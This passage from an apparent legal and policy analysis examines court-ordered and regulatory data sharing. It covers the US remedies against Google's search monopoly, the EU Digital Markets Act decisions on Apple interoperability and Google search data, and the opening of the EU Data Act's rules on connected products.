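| Google's text adverts, supplied live | No worse than any other customer's terms | Five-year licence | For display to the person who made the query |

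A search engine can show only pages it has found, and it finds them by crawling, which means using software to read pages across the web. From the index data, a rival would learn which addresses exist, which ones Google considers spam or duplicates, and how recently Google crawled each one. The rival would still have to fetch the pages and work out how to rank them. The judgment sets no schedule for refreshing this list, so it will go out of date.

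User-side data is more sensitive and probably more valuable. It covers anything a search engine can collect automatically from a user's device, but Google has to share only the data that went into the two sets of models. Google must also explain what each dataset contains, how it drew any sample, and what it did to protect privacy. The judge will decide how many times Google hands over this data. In setting any limit, he will consider how useful the datasets remain after the privacy treatment, because removing every rare query might protect users well but leave little that a rival could learn from.

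There is some evidence that more data helps a weaker search engine catch up. Microsoft's Bing is the default in the Edge browser on Windows desktops, and the judge found that the added traffic had brought its quality on desktops nearly level with Google's. But Bing received that traffic continuously and could test changes on it. A rival that gets two or three batches of Google's data over six years may not improve as much.

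#### The exemption for trade secrets

The section on user-side data does not require Google to disclose "intellectual property or trade secrets". Taken literally, this exception could cancel the rest of the section, because users' search records may well be trade secrets. Google keeps the records secret, and they are valuable to it largely because competitors do not have them.

The examples that follow in the judgment suggest a narrower meaning. They are algorithms, ranking signals and post-trained large language models, all of which Google's engineers built. According to the Justice Department's brief, Google need not hand over data that is "largely a product of engineering and innovation". The distinction is therefore between what Google made and what it collected from the public. It resembles the European Commission's distinction between Microsoft's source code and its specifications,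 but is harder to apply because engineers usually clean and label raw data before they train a model on it. Google must still share the spam score in the index data, which is plainly its own work, because the exemption covers only user-side data.

#### Price and licence terms

Marginal cost means the direct cost of producing one more copy. If it costs Google $50,000 in computing and staff time to prepare a dataset for one more rival, the rival pays $50,000, even if the data is worth a hundred times as much to it. This avoids the kind of long argument the Commission and Microsoft had over royalties, because Google cannot charge for the value of the data.

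Rivals may not sell the datasets, or share them without permission from the committee or the court. They may use the data only to serve users through a search engine, search adverts or an AI product that Google does not own. The plaintiffs and the committee write the template for this licence, with input from Google, and submit it to the judge. In Europe, Microsoft drafted its own licences, and revising them took years. Because Google does not write the first draft, it cannot use the drafting to cause delay, though it can still object to the result.

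Syndication, the supply of live search results, is temporary help for a rival that is still building its own engine. A company with 10 million US queries a year could answer 4 million of them with Google's results in the first year, and fewer each year after that. The company must send the committee audits of its use of the results. Only queries from human users in the United States count, which stops a rival from sending automated queries to copy Google's results in bulk. The rival also has information to protect, because every query it passes on reveals something about its customers to Google. Google may keep and use those queries only as far as the most restrictive of its existing syndication agreements allows.

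If Google believes in good faith that a rival has broken an agreement to syndicate search results, it can exercise its contractual rights at once, as long as it notifies the committee at the same time. If the agreement covers adverts, Google has to give notice first, and if the plaintiffs object and go to court, it must then wait two weeks, or longer if the judge intervenes. The rule for adverts seems better, since a small search engine that lost its results overnight might lose its users before anyone had ruled on the complaint.

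The judgment took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts six years. For four years after the judgment expires, the plaintiffs can still sue over earlier violations and ask for at least four more years of compliance. Google is in court challenging a separate European Union duty to share search data, according to Cybernews' *Google challenges EU search data order for AI rivals*.

### Who can become a Qualified Competitor

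Only a "Qualified Competitor" can receive any of this. The company must offer, or be a potential entrant in, US search, search adverts or generative AI products of the relevant kind. It must also:

- meet data security standards that the committee recommends and the plaintiffs approve, and accept regular audits of its security and privacy by the committee;
- show the plaintiffs a plan to invest and compete in, or with, the markets for search or search adverts;
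- pose no risk to US national security.

Judge Mehta included AI companies because chatbots became a serious threat to search engines between the 2023 trial and the 2025 remedies hearings. He rejected the plaintiffs' broader definition of an AI product, which would have covered the AI features of Gmail and Google Photos. His definition requires that answering questions on a wide variety of topics be one of the product's principal functions. It would clearly cover ChatGPT but not a program that only generates pictures.

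Google wanted the court to decide whether each applicant met the conditions. Judge Mehta assigned that decision to the plaintiffs, in consultation with the committee. He pointed out that Google had often warned against judges acting as "central planners".

Google did better on a second point, the risk that a company would win approval, take the data and never build anything. It argued that such a company might become a "white label" offering Google's results under another name, and it asked that every recipient reapply each year. The plaintiffs called this red tape and preferred to audit companies that aroused suspicion. Judge Mehta sided with Google, reasoning that audits examine past conduct and that the damage might be done before there was cause for one. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to be recertified easily.

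Annual review is a sensible but partial answer to free-riding. It can cut a company off from later datasets and live results, but it can't make engineers forget what they learned from earlier ones, and the influence of that earlier data may be hard to remove from a model already trained on it.

### The technical committee

The committee has five members. The Justice Department chooses one, a group of states led by Colorado chooses another, and Google chooses a third. A majority of those three then selects the remaining two, so Google cannot block a choice that both of the plaintiffs' nominees support. The Justice Department's nominee chairs the committee. Either side may challenge a nominee only for failing the eligibility rules, which prevents a long dispute over which side a nominee favors.

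Those rules mostly concern independence. Unless the judge makes an exception, the committee may not include anyone who worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months, or who acted as an expert in the case. Members may not work for any of these companies while they serve or for a year afterwards. Because the term "competitor" includes makers of AI chatbots, current employees of most companies that build search products cannot serve, but someone who left one seven months earlier could. The one-year wait makes it less likely that a member will take Google's methods straight to a competitor.

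On reasonable notice, the committee can interview Google's staff, copy documents, inspect premises and use any system that Google's own employees can use. It can study the source code and algorithms under a separate confidentiality agreement. Google pays the members and their staff. In the earlier Microsoft case, a European court refused to let the monitoring trustee have this kind of independent access or be funded by the company.

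In return for this access, the members may not speak publicly about their work. Everything they gather is "Highly Confidential", and they may share it only with one another, their staff, Google, the plaintiffs and the court. They report to the plaintiffs every three months for the first three years and every six months after that. The plaintiffs can use the reports as evidence when they enforce the judgment, but nobody can use them in another lawsuit or force a member to testify. These rules protect Google's secrets well, but they also mean the public will learn what the committee found mostly through the plaintiffs' court filings.

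Under the court's rules for advertising auctions, the committee and the plaintiffs can learn more than the public does. Google must report certain auction changes to them, and for each change it must either show what it told the public or explain why no public notice is necessary. A public notice must not reveal trade secrets. The plaintiffs, who have seen the change itself, can challenge a notice they find inadequate.

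Despite its access, the committee mainly makes recommendations, which cover security standards, how often Google hands over user data, how fast the syndication cap falls and which rivals qualify. If a recommendation concerns what the judgment means or requires, Google can contest it before Judge Mehta.

A competitor can complain to the plaintiffs, to the committee or to a compliance officer inside Google, who has 30 days to resolve or reject the complaint. If the committee receives the complaint, it must investigate, give Google a chance to respond and propose a cure. It may keep the complainant's name secret. The judgment gives outsiders no other right to enforce it, so a competitor that disagrees with the outcome has to persuade the plaintiffs to act, whereas Microsoft's European licensees could go to court themselves.

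### Complainants have secrets too

The committee needs information from Google's competitors to do its job. A search company might tell it which privacy technique would make the data useless, or what product the company hopes to build. But Google would struggle to contest a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it. By May 2026 both sides accepted that Google should see some of what outsiders submit, and they asked Judge Mehta to decide how much.

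The U.S. Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026), filed on 20 May, records their agreement that each committee recommendation would state its basis and identify the important information behind it. If that information came from an outsider, the committee could describe its substance instead of handing over the document. Google's outside lawyers and two of its in-house lawyers could read the material.

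Google wanted its lawyers to automatically receive, with the recommendation, every outside document and dataset that the committee had "considered". It argued that the committee was in effect an expert body advising the court about Google's property, so due process required access to the evidence. At trial, its lawyers would have seen such evidence and cross-examined the people who supplied it. Google also objected that it could not tell what the plaintiffs had left out as immaterial or repetitive. The time for objections started running when Google received a recommendation, so having to ask for documents would use up days it needed.

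The plaintiffs offered Google only the non-duplicative information that the committee had relied on for the important parts of a recommendation. In their example, a company called "Acme" urges a particular rate for phasing out syndication, and the committee runs its own tests and arrives at the same rate without using Acme's information. They argued that Google would then have no need to see what Acme had sent. They also warned that wider disclosure would deter people from speaking to the committee, and said that outsiders had already asked whether Google would find out that they had done so.

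Judge Mehta sided with the plaintiffs in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May. He wrote that the remedies depended on outsiders talking freely to the committee, and that giving Google automatic access might deter them. Google had cited no legal authority that entitles a company that has already lost its case to the disclosure it would get before trial. Google could still ask for more information and bring objections to court.

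His ruling seems right for recommendations that rest on the committee's own tests. It seems less sound where the committee relies on one competitor's account of, for example, how much a privacy safeguard would damage the data. A summary of that account may omit weaknesses that Google could use to challenge it, and Google may not know enough to ask for the original. The judge trusted the committee to "separate the wheat from the chaff", which depends heavily on the judgment of five people who cannot explain themselves publicly.

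#### Business plans

An applicant for certification has to show how it plans to compete with Google, and it would strongly want to keep that plan secret from the company. Colorado and its allied states proposed that nobody working for Google, including its outside lawyers, should see the plan. If Google objected to an applicant and the plan was relevant, the judge could read it in camera (in private).

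Google agreed to keep the plans from its own staff but wanted its outside lawyers to receive them automatically. Google said those lawyers had handled competitors' plans throughout the case without incident, and that it needed to know whether an applicant really meant to compete or was only pretending to in order to get its "valuable and proprietary information". An earlier statement by the plaintiffs also supported Google's position. When Judge Mehta asked in October 2025 whether Google would see an applicant's plan, they told him that their proposal worked that way.

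The Justice Department took a position between the two, and the judge adopted it. Google can have the information the committee relied on if Google believes in good faith that it needs that information to assess the certification. The judge will resolve disputes over disclosing a plan when someone asks him to. He noted that some applicants would be so obviously genuine that Google would not need their plans. That helps Microsoft more than it helps a start-up, which has little to show besides its plan and the most to lose if a competitor learns of it.

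#### What silence means

The last dispute concerned outsiders who supply a document and then do not respond to requests about it. Google may ask to share the document with more of its staff, such as privacy engineers, and the plaintiffs then pass the request to the supplier. If the supplier did not reply, the plaintiffs wanted to require Google to go to court, while Google wanted access unless the plaintiffs told it within two business days that the request was unreasonable. Google gave the example of someone who sends a frivolous complaint based on a social media post and never answers email again.

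Judge Mehta rejected both proposals and chose a simpler rule: "If the third party does not respond, Google shall receive the access requested." He held that a third party without the interest or diligence to protect information it volunteered gives up the right to object. The rule avoids many pointless motions, but it is harsher on a small company that misses an email than on a large one with lawyers monitoring the docket.

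Outsiders also have reason to be careful about complaining, because the court did not forbid Google from retaliating. Judge Mehta's September 2025 opinion, reprinted in part in Picker's casebook *Antitrust* (2025), rejected the proposed ban as too vague. Many companies that compete with Google also depend on it for traffic, adverts or software. The committee can give complainants some of the protection a ban would have provided by hiding their names, but a complaint about an unusual feature may still reveal who made it.

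The problem would arise under almost any scheme that lets outsiders report on a powerful firm, because the firm has a fair claim to know the case against it and the people who supply that case may have trade secrets of their own. Under Judge Mehta's order, Google first receives reasons, then documents when it needs them, and the judge rules if the two sides still disagree. The drawback is delay, because each step can produce a dispute.

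### A slow start

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), dated 4 May, shows how long the technical committee took to start work. Judge Mehta appointed the first three members on 21 January. They then spent more than two months negotiating with the plaintiffs and Google over their contracts, confidentiality duties and protection against lawsuits, and began working fully on 30 March. In the next five weeks they set up a legal entity, hired a controller and a head of human resources, and picked two candidates for the remaining seats.

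Google had complied with some of its duties. It said it had done everything needed to comply with the new limits on its contracts, which had applied since 3 February. It sent documents about its syndication agreements to the committee four days after receiving a demand for them, and it paid the committee's first invoices within three weeks. The plaintiffs rejected Google's first candidate for compliance officer but accepted its second, Terry Morrison-Wells, Alphabet's head of enterprise risk management.

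Other matters moved more slowly. Google did not send a first draft of the agreement on source code access until 14 April, and nobody had signed an agreement by the date of the report. The committee, which was planning how to keep Google's information safe, had asked for Google's security recommendations, a list of the laws Google thought relevant, and an interview with an employee who knew the subject. The plaintiffs passed these requests on to Google on 2 April. A month later Google said it had identified the right employee, but it had not named the person or supplied anything else.

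This account comes from Google's opponents, and a month is a short time in a case that began in 2020. But the committee was asking how to protect Google's own secrets, so Google had good reason to reply. The committee also could not obtain much of the sensitive material it needed until the security plan was ready. A firm can therefore delay an inspection considerably by putting off discussion of its conditions.

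The plaintiffs and Judge Mehta expected competitors to begin receiving data and search results in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. The process is longest for user-side data, because the plaintiffs must choose the privacy safeguards and Google then has up to six months to build them. If the plaintiffs had chosen the safeguards on 1 July 2026, Google could have taken until the new year. Competitors can receive index data within 30 days of certification, but they cannot apply for certification until there are security standards.

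Koenig (2026), in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, reported that the judge voiced growing concern at a hearing on 30 October about continued delays in the preparations. Google blamed the plaintiffs, telling the court that they wanted measures that went beyond the remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

How AI companies could use Google's live results was unsettled. A chatbot can look up search results and compose its answer from them, which engineers call grounding. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reported that the committee told Judge Mehta in November that Google could supply results to AI companies while blocking grounding. A block would ease Google's worry that AI companies will build their products on its work, but it would also make the results less useful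 to those companies. The judge had included them largely because chatbots grounded in search had begun to do the job of a search engine.

### The appeals

Google is appealing both the finding that it broke the law and the remedies. It mainly argues that it won its position fairly. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes the company as arguing, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." If the D.C. Circuit accepts this argument and reverses the finding, Google will no longer have to share its data.

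Google also challenges the duty to share itself. It contends that an antitrust order should go no further than necessary, and that Judge Mehta should have worked out how much its rivals would have gained without the illegal contracts and restored only that. It compares forced sharing with a breakup of the company, for which courts demand stronger proof. It adds that Apple and others chose Google because they thought it was better.

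In its brief of 21 October 2026, the Justice Department replied that no court can reconstruct how the search market would have developed over the last decade without Google's contracts, and that Google's own expert accepted that "nobody is going to" do so. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in the Microsoft case, where it refused to make the government bear the uncertainty that Microsoft's conduct had created. The department denies that sharing resembles a breakup, because Google keeps its engineering, receives payment, and gives nobody the perpetual free licence that the D.C. Circuit rejected in 2004. It adds that Apple and others expressed their preferences while Google's contracts were preventing its rivals from improving.

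The department has the stronger legal argument, at least in a court bound by its own Microsoft decisions. It also cites a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling that upheld an order giving other app stores access to the catalogue of Google's Play Store. Google had objected that it owed part of its advantage to lawful success. The court held that an order may affect lawful advantages too, if it is a reasonable way to reduce the effects of the illegal conduct. That ruling does not bind the D.C. Circuit. Google's complaint also has some moral force, even if it fails in law, because the data it must share will include plenty that it would have collected anyway.

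The provisions on AI look more vulnerable to challenge. Google argues that AI products were not part of the markets in which it broke the law, and that chatbots do not help other search engines compete, whereas the browsers and Java in the Microsoft case could have helped rival operating systems. The Justice Department replies that Google itself proposed extending the limits on its contracts to AI. It points out that AI companies lack search data just as small search engines do, and that an Apple executive testified they might threaten Google more in the coming years than its current rivals. The 2002 judgment supports the department, since it covered server software that had played no part in the original violation. But the D.C. Circuit has also warned that a judge has less freedom when looking ahead to new technology, and letting some of the best-funded companies in the world use Google's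 data is a bigger step than forbidding Google to pay for exclusivity.

Microsoft, OpenAI and DuckDuckGo, which are likely recipients of the search data, filed briefs as outside parties. So did Apple, Mozilla and Samsung, which distribute Google's search engine.

The government is also appealing because it thinks the remedies are too weak. Judge Mehta stopped Google from buying exclusivity but let it keep paying for default placement, because he feared that banning the payments would hurt the companies that receive them. He admitted that this "could blunt the effectiveness of the remedies" and hoped that Google would not outbid everyone. The Justice Department argues that he had no right to weigh harm to those companies until he had made sure that the remedy would restore competition. These payments limit what mandated disclosure can achieve, since a rival could use Google's data to build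 an equally good search engine and still find that Google had paid for default placement.

Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), but the D.C. Circuit scheduled the argument for January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). The judges may well hear Google's objections to sharing the data before any competitor has had time to use it.

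## Apple and Google under the EU's Digital Markets Act

Judge Mehta could order Google to share search data only because it had lost an antitrust trial, but in Europe Google has a similar duty because of its size. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a regulation adopted in 2022, sets standing rules for "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. MacTech's *Court rules against Apple’s challenge* (2026) lists the thresholds: a market value of €75 billion, annual turnover of €7.5 billion and 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company has to meet only one of the two financial thresholds. The European Commission designated Apple and Alphabet, Google's parent company, as gatekeepers in September 2023.

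Once a company is designated a gatekeeper, the Commission does not have to prove most of what it had to prove against Microsoft. A smartwatch maker that wants its product to work with the iPhone does not have to show that it would otherwise go out of business, and Apple cannot defend a refusal by pointing to competitors that are doing well.

### Two duties and the decisions that spell them out

Article 6(7) of the Act, which covers operating systems, requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective interoperability with the same hardware and software features that its own products use. The gatekeeper may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system, but it must justify them. Under Article 6(11), a gatekeeper that runs a search engine must offer rival search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on FRAND terms, after anonymising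 the personal data.

Both articles are short, so a gatekeeper and its rivals can easily disagree about what "effective" or "fair" requires. The Commission can settle this with a "specification decision", which sets out in detail what the gatekeeper must do. A gatekeeper that has received one would find it hard to argue, as Microsoft did, that nobody told it how to comply. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025), the Commission must send the gatekeeper its preliminary findings within three months of opening proceedings and should finish within six. The decision is binding, but it does not find that the gatekeeper broke the law, and it carries no fine. The Commission needs a separate non-compliance case to find a breach or impose a fine. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, according to Reuters' *Apple loses challenge against EU's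 rules over App Store, iPhone rules*.

### Apple's request process

Apple first responded to Article 6(7) by inviting developers to request features. Apple alone decided whether a request fell under the Act and whether a solution was feasible, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The carrot of the European Commission's DMA enforcement*. The Commission objected that such a system leaves the gatekeeper in control of "whether, when and how interoperability will be provided", as quoted in Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Interoperability by design or denial* (2025).

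On 19 March 2025 the Commission adopted two decisions about Apple. The first requires Apple to open nine iPhone features to other companies' devices. At the time, for example, only an Apple Watch could show pictures in iPhone notifications, and only Apple's headphones could switch automatically from a laptop playing music to an iPhone with an incoming call. Apple must give other companies' products access that works equally well, and must offer them any new function of these features as soon as its own products have it. Most of the deadlines fell in 2025 and 2026, and the last is in June 2027.

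The second decision keeps the request process for other features but puts limits on each stage. The European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* gives the timetable.

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Apple decides whether the request is eligible | 20 working days |
| Apple sends the developer a project plan | 40 working days |
| The developer comments on the plan | 5 working days, and Apple answers in 5 to 10 |
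| Apple builds the solution | 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on difficulty |
| Apple releases it in an update | At most 24 months for the whole process |
| The developer appeals against a refusal | 15 working days |
| Apple's internal review board decides | 30 working days |
| An independent expert conciliates | 3 months |

Developers need to know that a feature exists before they can ask for it, so Apple must answer "reference queries", in which a developer asks how the iPhone supports something that an Apple product does, and make the answers available to all developers. Once a solution is ready, Apple must publish complete documentation for it. If Apple later withdraws the solution, it must give notice and keep supporting it for at least three major releases of the operating system.

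The Free Software Foundation Europe's statement *DMA* (2025) criticised the long deadlines and said that the final documentation duties were not strict enough. Two years is a long wait for a small company, whose product may be out of date by the time Apple finishes.

#### The developer's secrets

When a competitor requests interoperability, it reveals to Apple what it is planning to build. Apple may use confidential information from developers only to provide interoperability, and must keep it from the teams that make Apple's own devices and services. A developer can also choose whether other developers see its request in full, in part or not at all. The restriction on Apple is sensible but hard to enforce from outside, because if Apple launched a similar product a year later, the developer would struggle to show that the idea had come from its request.

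#### Contesting a refusal

When Apple refuses a request, it must say which conditions the developer failed to meet and what the developer can do next. If Apple refuses on the 20th working day and both sides then use all the time they have, the internal review would end 45 working days later and conciliation about three months after that. The whole process would take roughly six months, and the conciliator's recommendation would bind Apple only if Apple agreed to it.

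Conciliation is useful mainly for good-faith technical disagreements, where a neutral engineer may persuade both sides. Apple pays the conciliation costs of small and medium-sized companies. It must also report every refusal, with its reasons, to the Commission, and the possibility of a non-compliance case probably puts more pressure on Apple than the conciliator does.

### Apple's objections

Apple challenged the specification decisions in the EU's General Court on 30 May 2025. It argues that the Commission exceeded its powers and breached the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025). Digital Watch's *Apple sues European Commission over DMA interoperability ruling* reports that Apple complained the decisions would benefit "data-hungry" companies such as Meta and Samsung.

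Apple says it is protecting its customers' secrets, whereas Microsoft had mostly defended its own. An iPhone notification may contain a security code from a bank or a message from a doctor, and a list of saved Wi-Fi networks can suggest where the phone's owner has been. Under the Commission's decision, other companies' devices can receive both. Apple may apply the same user controls and permissions to Wi-Fi information that it applies to its own devices, but this does not make the risk equal, because a customer who trusts Apple with the information may know nothing about the maker of a cheap watch.

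The exception in Article 6(7) does not fit this concern well, because it protects the integrity of the operating system and its features, and a watch could copy every notification to a distant server without damaging the iPhone. Data protection law would still apply to the watch's maker, but only a regulator or a court could enforce it, probably after the notifications had been copied. In its September submission to the Commission's review of the Act, Apple (2025) asked for the Act to be repealed or, failing that, for a duty to involve the EU's data-protection and cybersecurity agencies in decisions that affect privacy. The second request is reasonable, and it would also test Apple's claims, since an outside agency could judge which of the risks were serious.

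On 8 July 2026 Apple lost a separate case challenging its designation as a gatekeeper for the App Store and iOS. Reuters reported that Apple could still appeal on points of law. Its challenge to the specification decisions was still open later that month, according to FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026).

### Google's first offer of search data

Google began licensing search data in Europe on 6 March 2024, a day before Article 6(11) started to apply to it. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, a trade-press account of the Commission's published reasoning, reports that the programme attracted one licensee, which bought only a small sample.

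The search data Google released was of little use. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. By Google's own figures, this and a second filter removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. The filters removed the rare queries that a small search engine needs help with, since it can already interpret common ones such as "weather Paris". The data was also four and a half months old on average, and a company with less than €500 million in search revenue would have paid about €3.3 million for a single quarter.

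The Commission spent two years trying to persuade Google to improve its offer. In March 2025 it asked for one week of Irish search data to test Google's privacy method. Google provided working access in July and, after the Commission found inconsistencies, a new dataset in September. This is the Commission's account, but it helps explain why the Commission turned to a procedure with a six-month limit. It opened proceedings on search data and on Android on 27 January 2026 and adopted decisions in both on 16 July.

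Under the search decision, Google must supply daily batches of search records but does not have to share its algorithms. The records show what people searched for, which results they saw and where on the page, and what they clicked. The data must be at least seven days old, and each recipient can have it for up to five years.

### Who qualifies, and whether chatbots do

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists the conditions a company must meet to receive data from Google. It must have had at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU over the past year. It must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Google can reject companies under EU sanctions, companies controlled by a country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data-protection risk, and companies that would send the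 data outside the European Economic Area without equivalent protection.

Under these tests, a three-year-old company that added search to its product a year ago meets neither the two-year condition nor the one for new companies, however much money it has raised. A one-year-old company with €10 million and a million users also has to wait. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* similarly criticizes the rules for excluding technically excellent newcomers without much capital. It also objects that Google, a private company, has to judge whether a foreign state controls an applicant, a judgment governments normally make with the help of intelligence services. In the American case, the plaintiffs decide who qualifies.

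AI chatbots qualify if they offer search. Google argued that they are virtual assistants and cannot handle a query from someone who only wants to reach a particular website. The Commission answered that chatbots provide such links, and that their web-search component crawls, indexes and ranks pages as a search engine does. That description of the technology seems right. A company may use the data to improve how its chatbot finds and selects web pages, but not to train the underlying general-purpose model. It must keep records of any models it trains on the data, which its auditors can check.

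The Commission concluded that people also reach Google Search through Gemini, Google's chatbot, but it left the terms for sharing Gemini's data to later talks. If people move from the search page to Gemini before those talks end, the shared data will cover less and less of what they ask.

### How Google must anonymise the data

Google has to put each day's records through four steps:

1. It deletes usernames, IP addresses, exact times and other details that point to a person or device.
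2. It removes queries that are unusually long or contain a rare element, such as a surname that no more than 50 signed-in users have searched for in 13 months.
3. It groups the remaining queries by language, region and type of device. If a group has fewer than 1,000 signed-in users that day, Google replaces the region with the country, and if the group is still too small, it removes those queries.
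4. It links queries from the same user only if one clearly follows from another, such as a corrected spelling, and never more than three.

According to PPC Land, the second step removes only 10% to 20% of unique queries. That step tests the parts of a query, while Google's old rule tested the whole query. Few people have typed "bus from dundrum to red cow", an example in the decision, but many have typed each of its words.

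A combination of common words can still identify someone. The words in "headmaster affair village choir" are all common, but everyone in the village might know whom the query concerns and guess who made it. Google said its staff had re-identified several people in under two hours using the Commission's April draft. The Commission replied that Google had picked extreme cases, had put 10 to 15 engineers on the work over at least two months, and had ignored the security that recipients must provide. It nevertheless raised the minimum group size from 50 users to 1,000. A report by the Commission's experts gave a 20% success rate for linking very similar queries to the same person in groups of 5,000, but the correct figure was about 50%.

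The Commission's answer is reasonable about how often re-identification would happen, but it would not reassure someone whose search a colleague had recognised. Contracts provide the rest of the protection. A recipient must keep the data on a separate system, must not combine it with other data or try to identify anyone, and must delete it after 13 months. An independent auditor checks the safeguards before the recipient gets any data, again within six months, and then every year.

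Google argues that contracts cannot make up for sharing data that still identifies people. The Commission reads Article 6(11) as requiring anonymity for the person who searches but not for people named in the query, so a search for the footballer Kylian Mbappé can keep his name. Wolters Kluwer considers the final version a real improvement on the draft but doubts that it meets the standard for anonymous data in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

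Some of the public criticism of the draft is hard to weigh, because Google had contacted more than 60 outside people and organisations about the consultation and confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission said it judged each response on its merits.

### The price of the data

Google wanted to price the data by its value, estimated from comparable products. Its calculations on this basis ran as high as $20 billion to $25 billion, and it said a price based on cost would be expropriatory. Prospective recipients answered that the data is a by-product of people using Google, and that much of its value comes from the fact that they cannot get it elsewhere. The Commission had made a similar argument about Microsoft's protocols.

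Under the decision, Google can charge the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return on the capital it needs for this, up to its average cost of capital (roughly what its investors and lenders expect to earn). It can also charge recipients other than small and medium-sized companies a further margin if they are as large as a gatekeeper or if Google shows that its own use of the data does not cover the cost of collecting it.

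Suppose Google spends €6 million building the system, and six companies have qualified or started an audit within the first six months. Each pays €1 million towards that cost, and so does any company that joins later. If the system then costs €2.4 million a year to run, the six recipients pay €400,000 each. If three of them leave, the remaining three pay €800,000 each. Equal shares are simple to calculate, but they favour the largest recipients. A search engine with 60,000 users would pay as much towards these costs as one with 60 million, whereas Google's old prices rose with the buyer's revenue.

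Before paying, a company can look at a free sample of 1,000 rows and an artificial dataset of up to 10 million queries. Once it has passed an audit, it can also test a larger sample of real data.

The Commission has the final say on the price, subject to review by the courts. Google must show it the calculation and give recipients a version without business secrets if they ask. The Commission may audit the costs and, if it disagrees with the result, order a new calculation. Wolters Kluwer points out that no independent auditor has to verify Google's costs, and that rivals get no interim access while the price is in dispute. A provisional price with a later refund would have fixed the second problem, because Google would have gained nothing by prolonging the dispute.

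### Android features for AI assistants

The other July decision applies the free-access rule in Article 6(7) to Android. Google must let competing AI assistants respond to a voice command, as its own assistant responds to "Hey Google", and carry out tasks in other apps, such as booking a taxi. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says users will start to see the changes in July 2027.

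An AI assistant that can book a taxi can also spend its user's money by mistake or read private messages on behalf of a dishonest developer. The final decision therefore places five features under a certification scheme, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026). Some certification is justified, but Google runs the scheme and will certify products that compete with its own assistant. An independent body could have checked the same risks without that conflict of interest.

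Google asked the General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul both decisions, Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026) reported. It had also requested interim relief, according to *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) by the law firm Macfarlanes. Unless the court suspends the deadlines, Google must start sharing search data in January 2027, as etailment's *Alphabet-Klage* (2026) explains. Google's main warning was of "irreversible harm", according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). That concern has merit, because a later judgment could not undo the identification of a person. But delay can also do lasting harm, as Microsoft's competitors found. DuckDuckGo, a search engine marketed on privacy, said that the anonymisation method was sound and that Google was mainly trying to gain time.

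### Free access and priced access

A patent owner usually wants more licensees, so the danger is that it will charge them too much. Wolters Kluwer argues that cost-based pricing reverses this incentive. Google earns almost nothing from the recipients of its data and may lose users to them, so it has reason to delay or to make the data less useful. Apple has even more reason to obstruct requests, since it provides access for free and each request takes up its engineers' time. For both companies, the deadlines and the rules on quality therefore matter more than the price.

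Apple benefits when another company makes good headphones, because they make the iPhone more attractive, even if Apple sells fewer of its own. Google gains nothing comparable when a rival's search results improve, so it can be expected to resist harder. But Apple gives up more of its head start. It has to share new functions of the nine features as soon as its own devices have them, which reduces what it can earn by inventing them. Google can still keep improvements to its algorithms to itself.

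With free access, recipients do not have to prove that they are serious businesses. A student with an idea for a new device can read Apple's published documentation without signing a licence. But requesting a feature is also free, so Apple will receive some requests that would benefit very few people, and it needs a way to turn them down. A modest price discourages such requests, though Google's original price discouraged nearly everyone.

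Google could not publish its search data as Apple can publish an interface, because publishing it would expose the people who had searched. Even if the data were free, recipients would still need the separate computer system, the staff controls and the yearly audit. For a small search engine, these may well cost more than the data.

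## Connected products and cars: refusing access on grounds of secrecy or security

Apple and Google have duties under the Digital Markets Act because they are very large. The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) covers far more companies. It applies to connected products, meaning goods such as cars, tractors, medical devices and factory machines that collect data about their own use and can transmit it. Small manufacturers are mostly exempt. Few of the companies it covers have a monopoly, and many have real trade secrets, so EU lawmakers had to decide when a company may refuse access.

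### What a user can demand

The right of access belongs to the product's user, meaning whoever owns, rents or leases it. A farmer who leases a tractor can demand the readings from its sensors free of charge. The farmer can also tell the company that holds the readings (the "data holder", often the manufacturer) to send them to an independent mechanic. Gatekeepers such as Apple and Google can't receive data in this way.

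The Act covers raw data and data that the holder has processed only enough to make it usable, but not conclusions that the holder draws with its own complex algorithms. The mechanic can therefore get the engine's temperature readings but not the manufacturer's prediction that the water pump will fail next month. This limit keeps many of a manufacturer's most valuable secrets out of the dispute. Judge Mehta made a similar distinction between the data Google collected and the technology it built.

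Recipients may use the data to compete in repairs and other services, but not to develop a competing connected product. A mechanic can use a tractor's readings to take business from the manufacturer's own workshops, but a rival manufacturer can't use them to design a tractor. The same ban would have made Microsoft's protocol licences useless to its rivals.

### From labelling a secret to refusing access

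A holder can't normally refuse a request just because the data includes a trade secret. If the data meets the legal tests for one, the Act provides for four stages:

1. The holder identifies which data are trade secrets, and marks them in the metadata (the descriptive information that accompanies the data).
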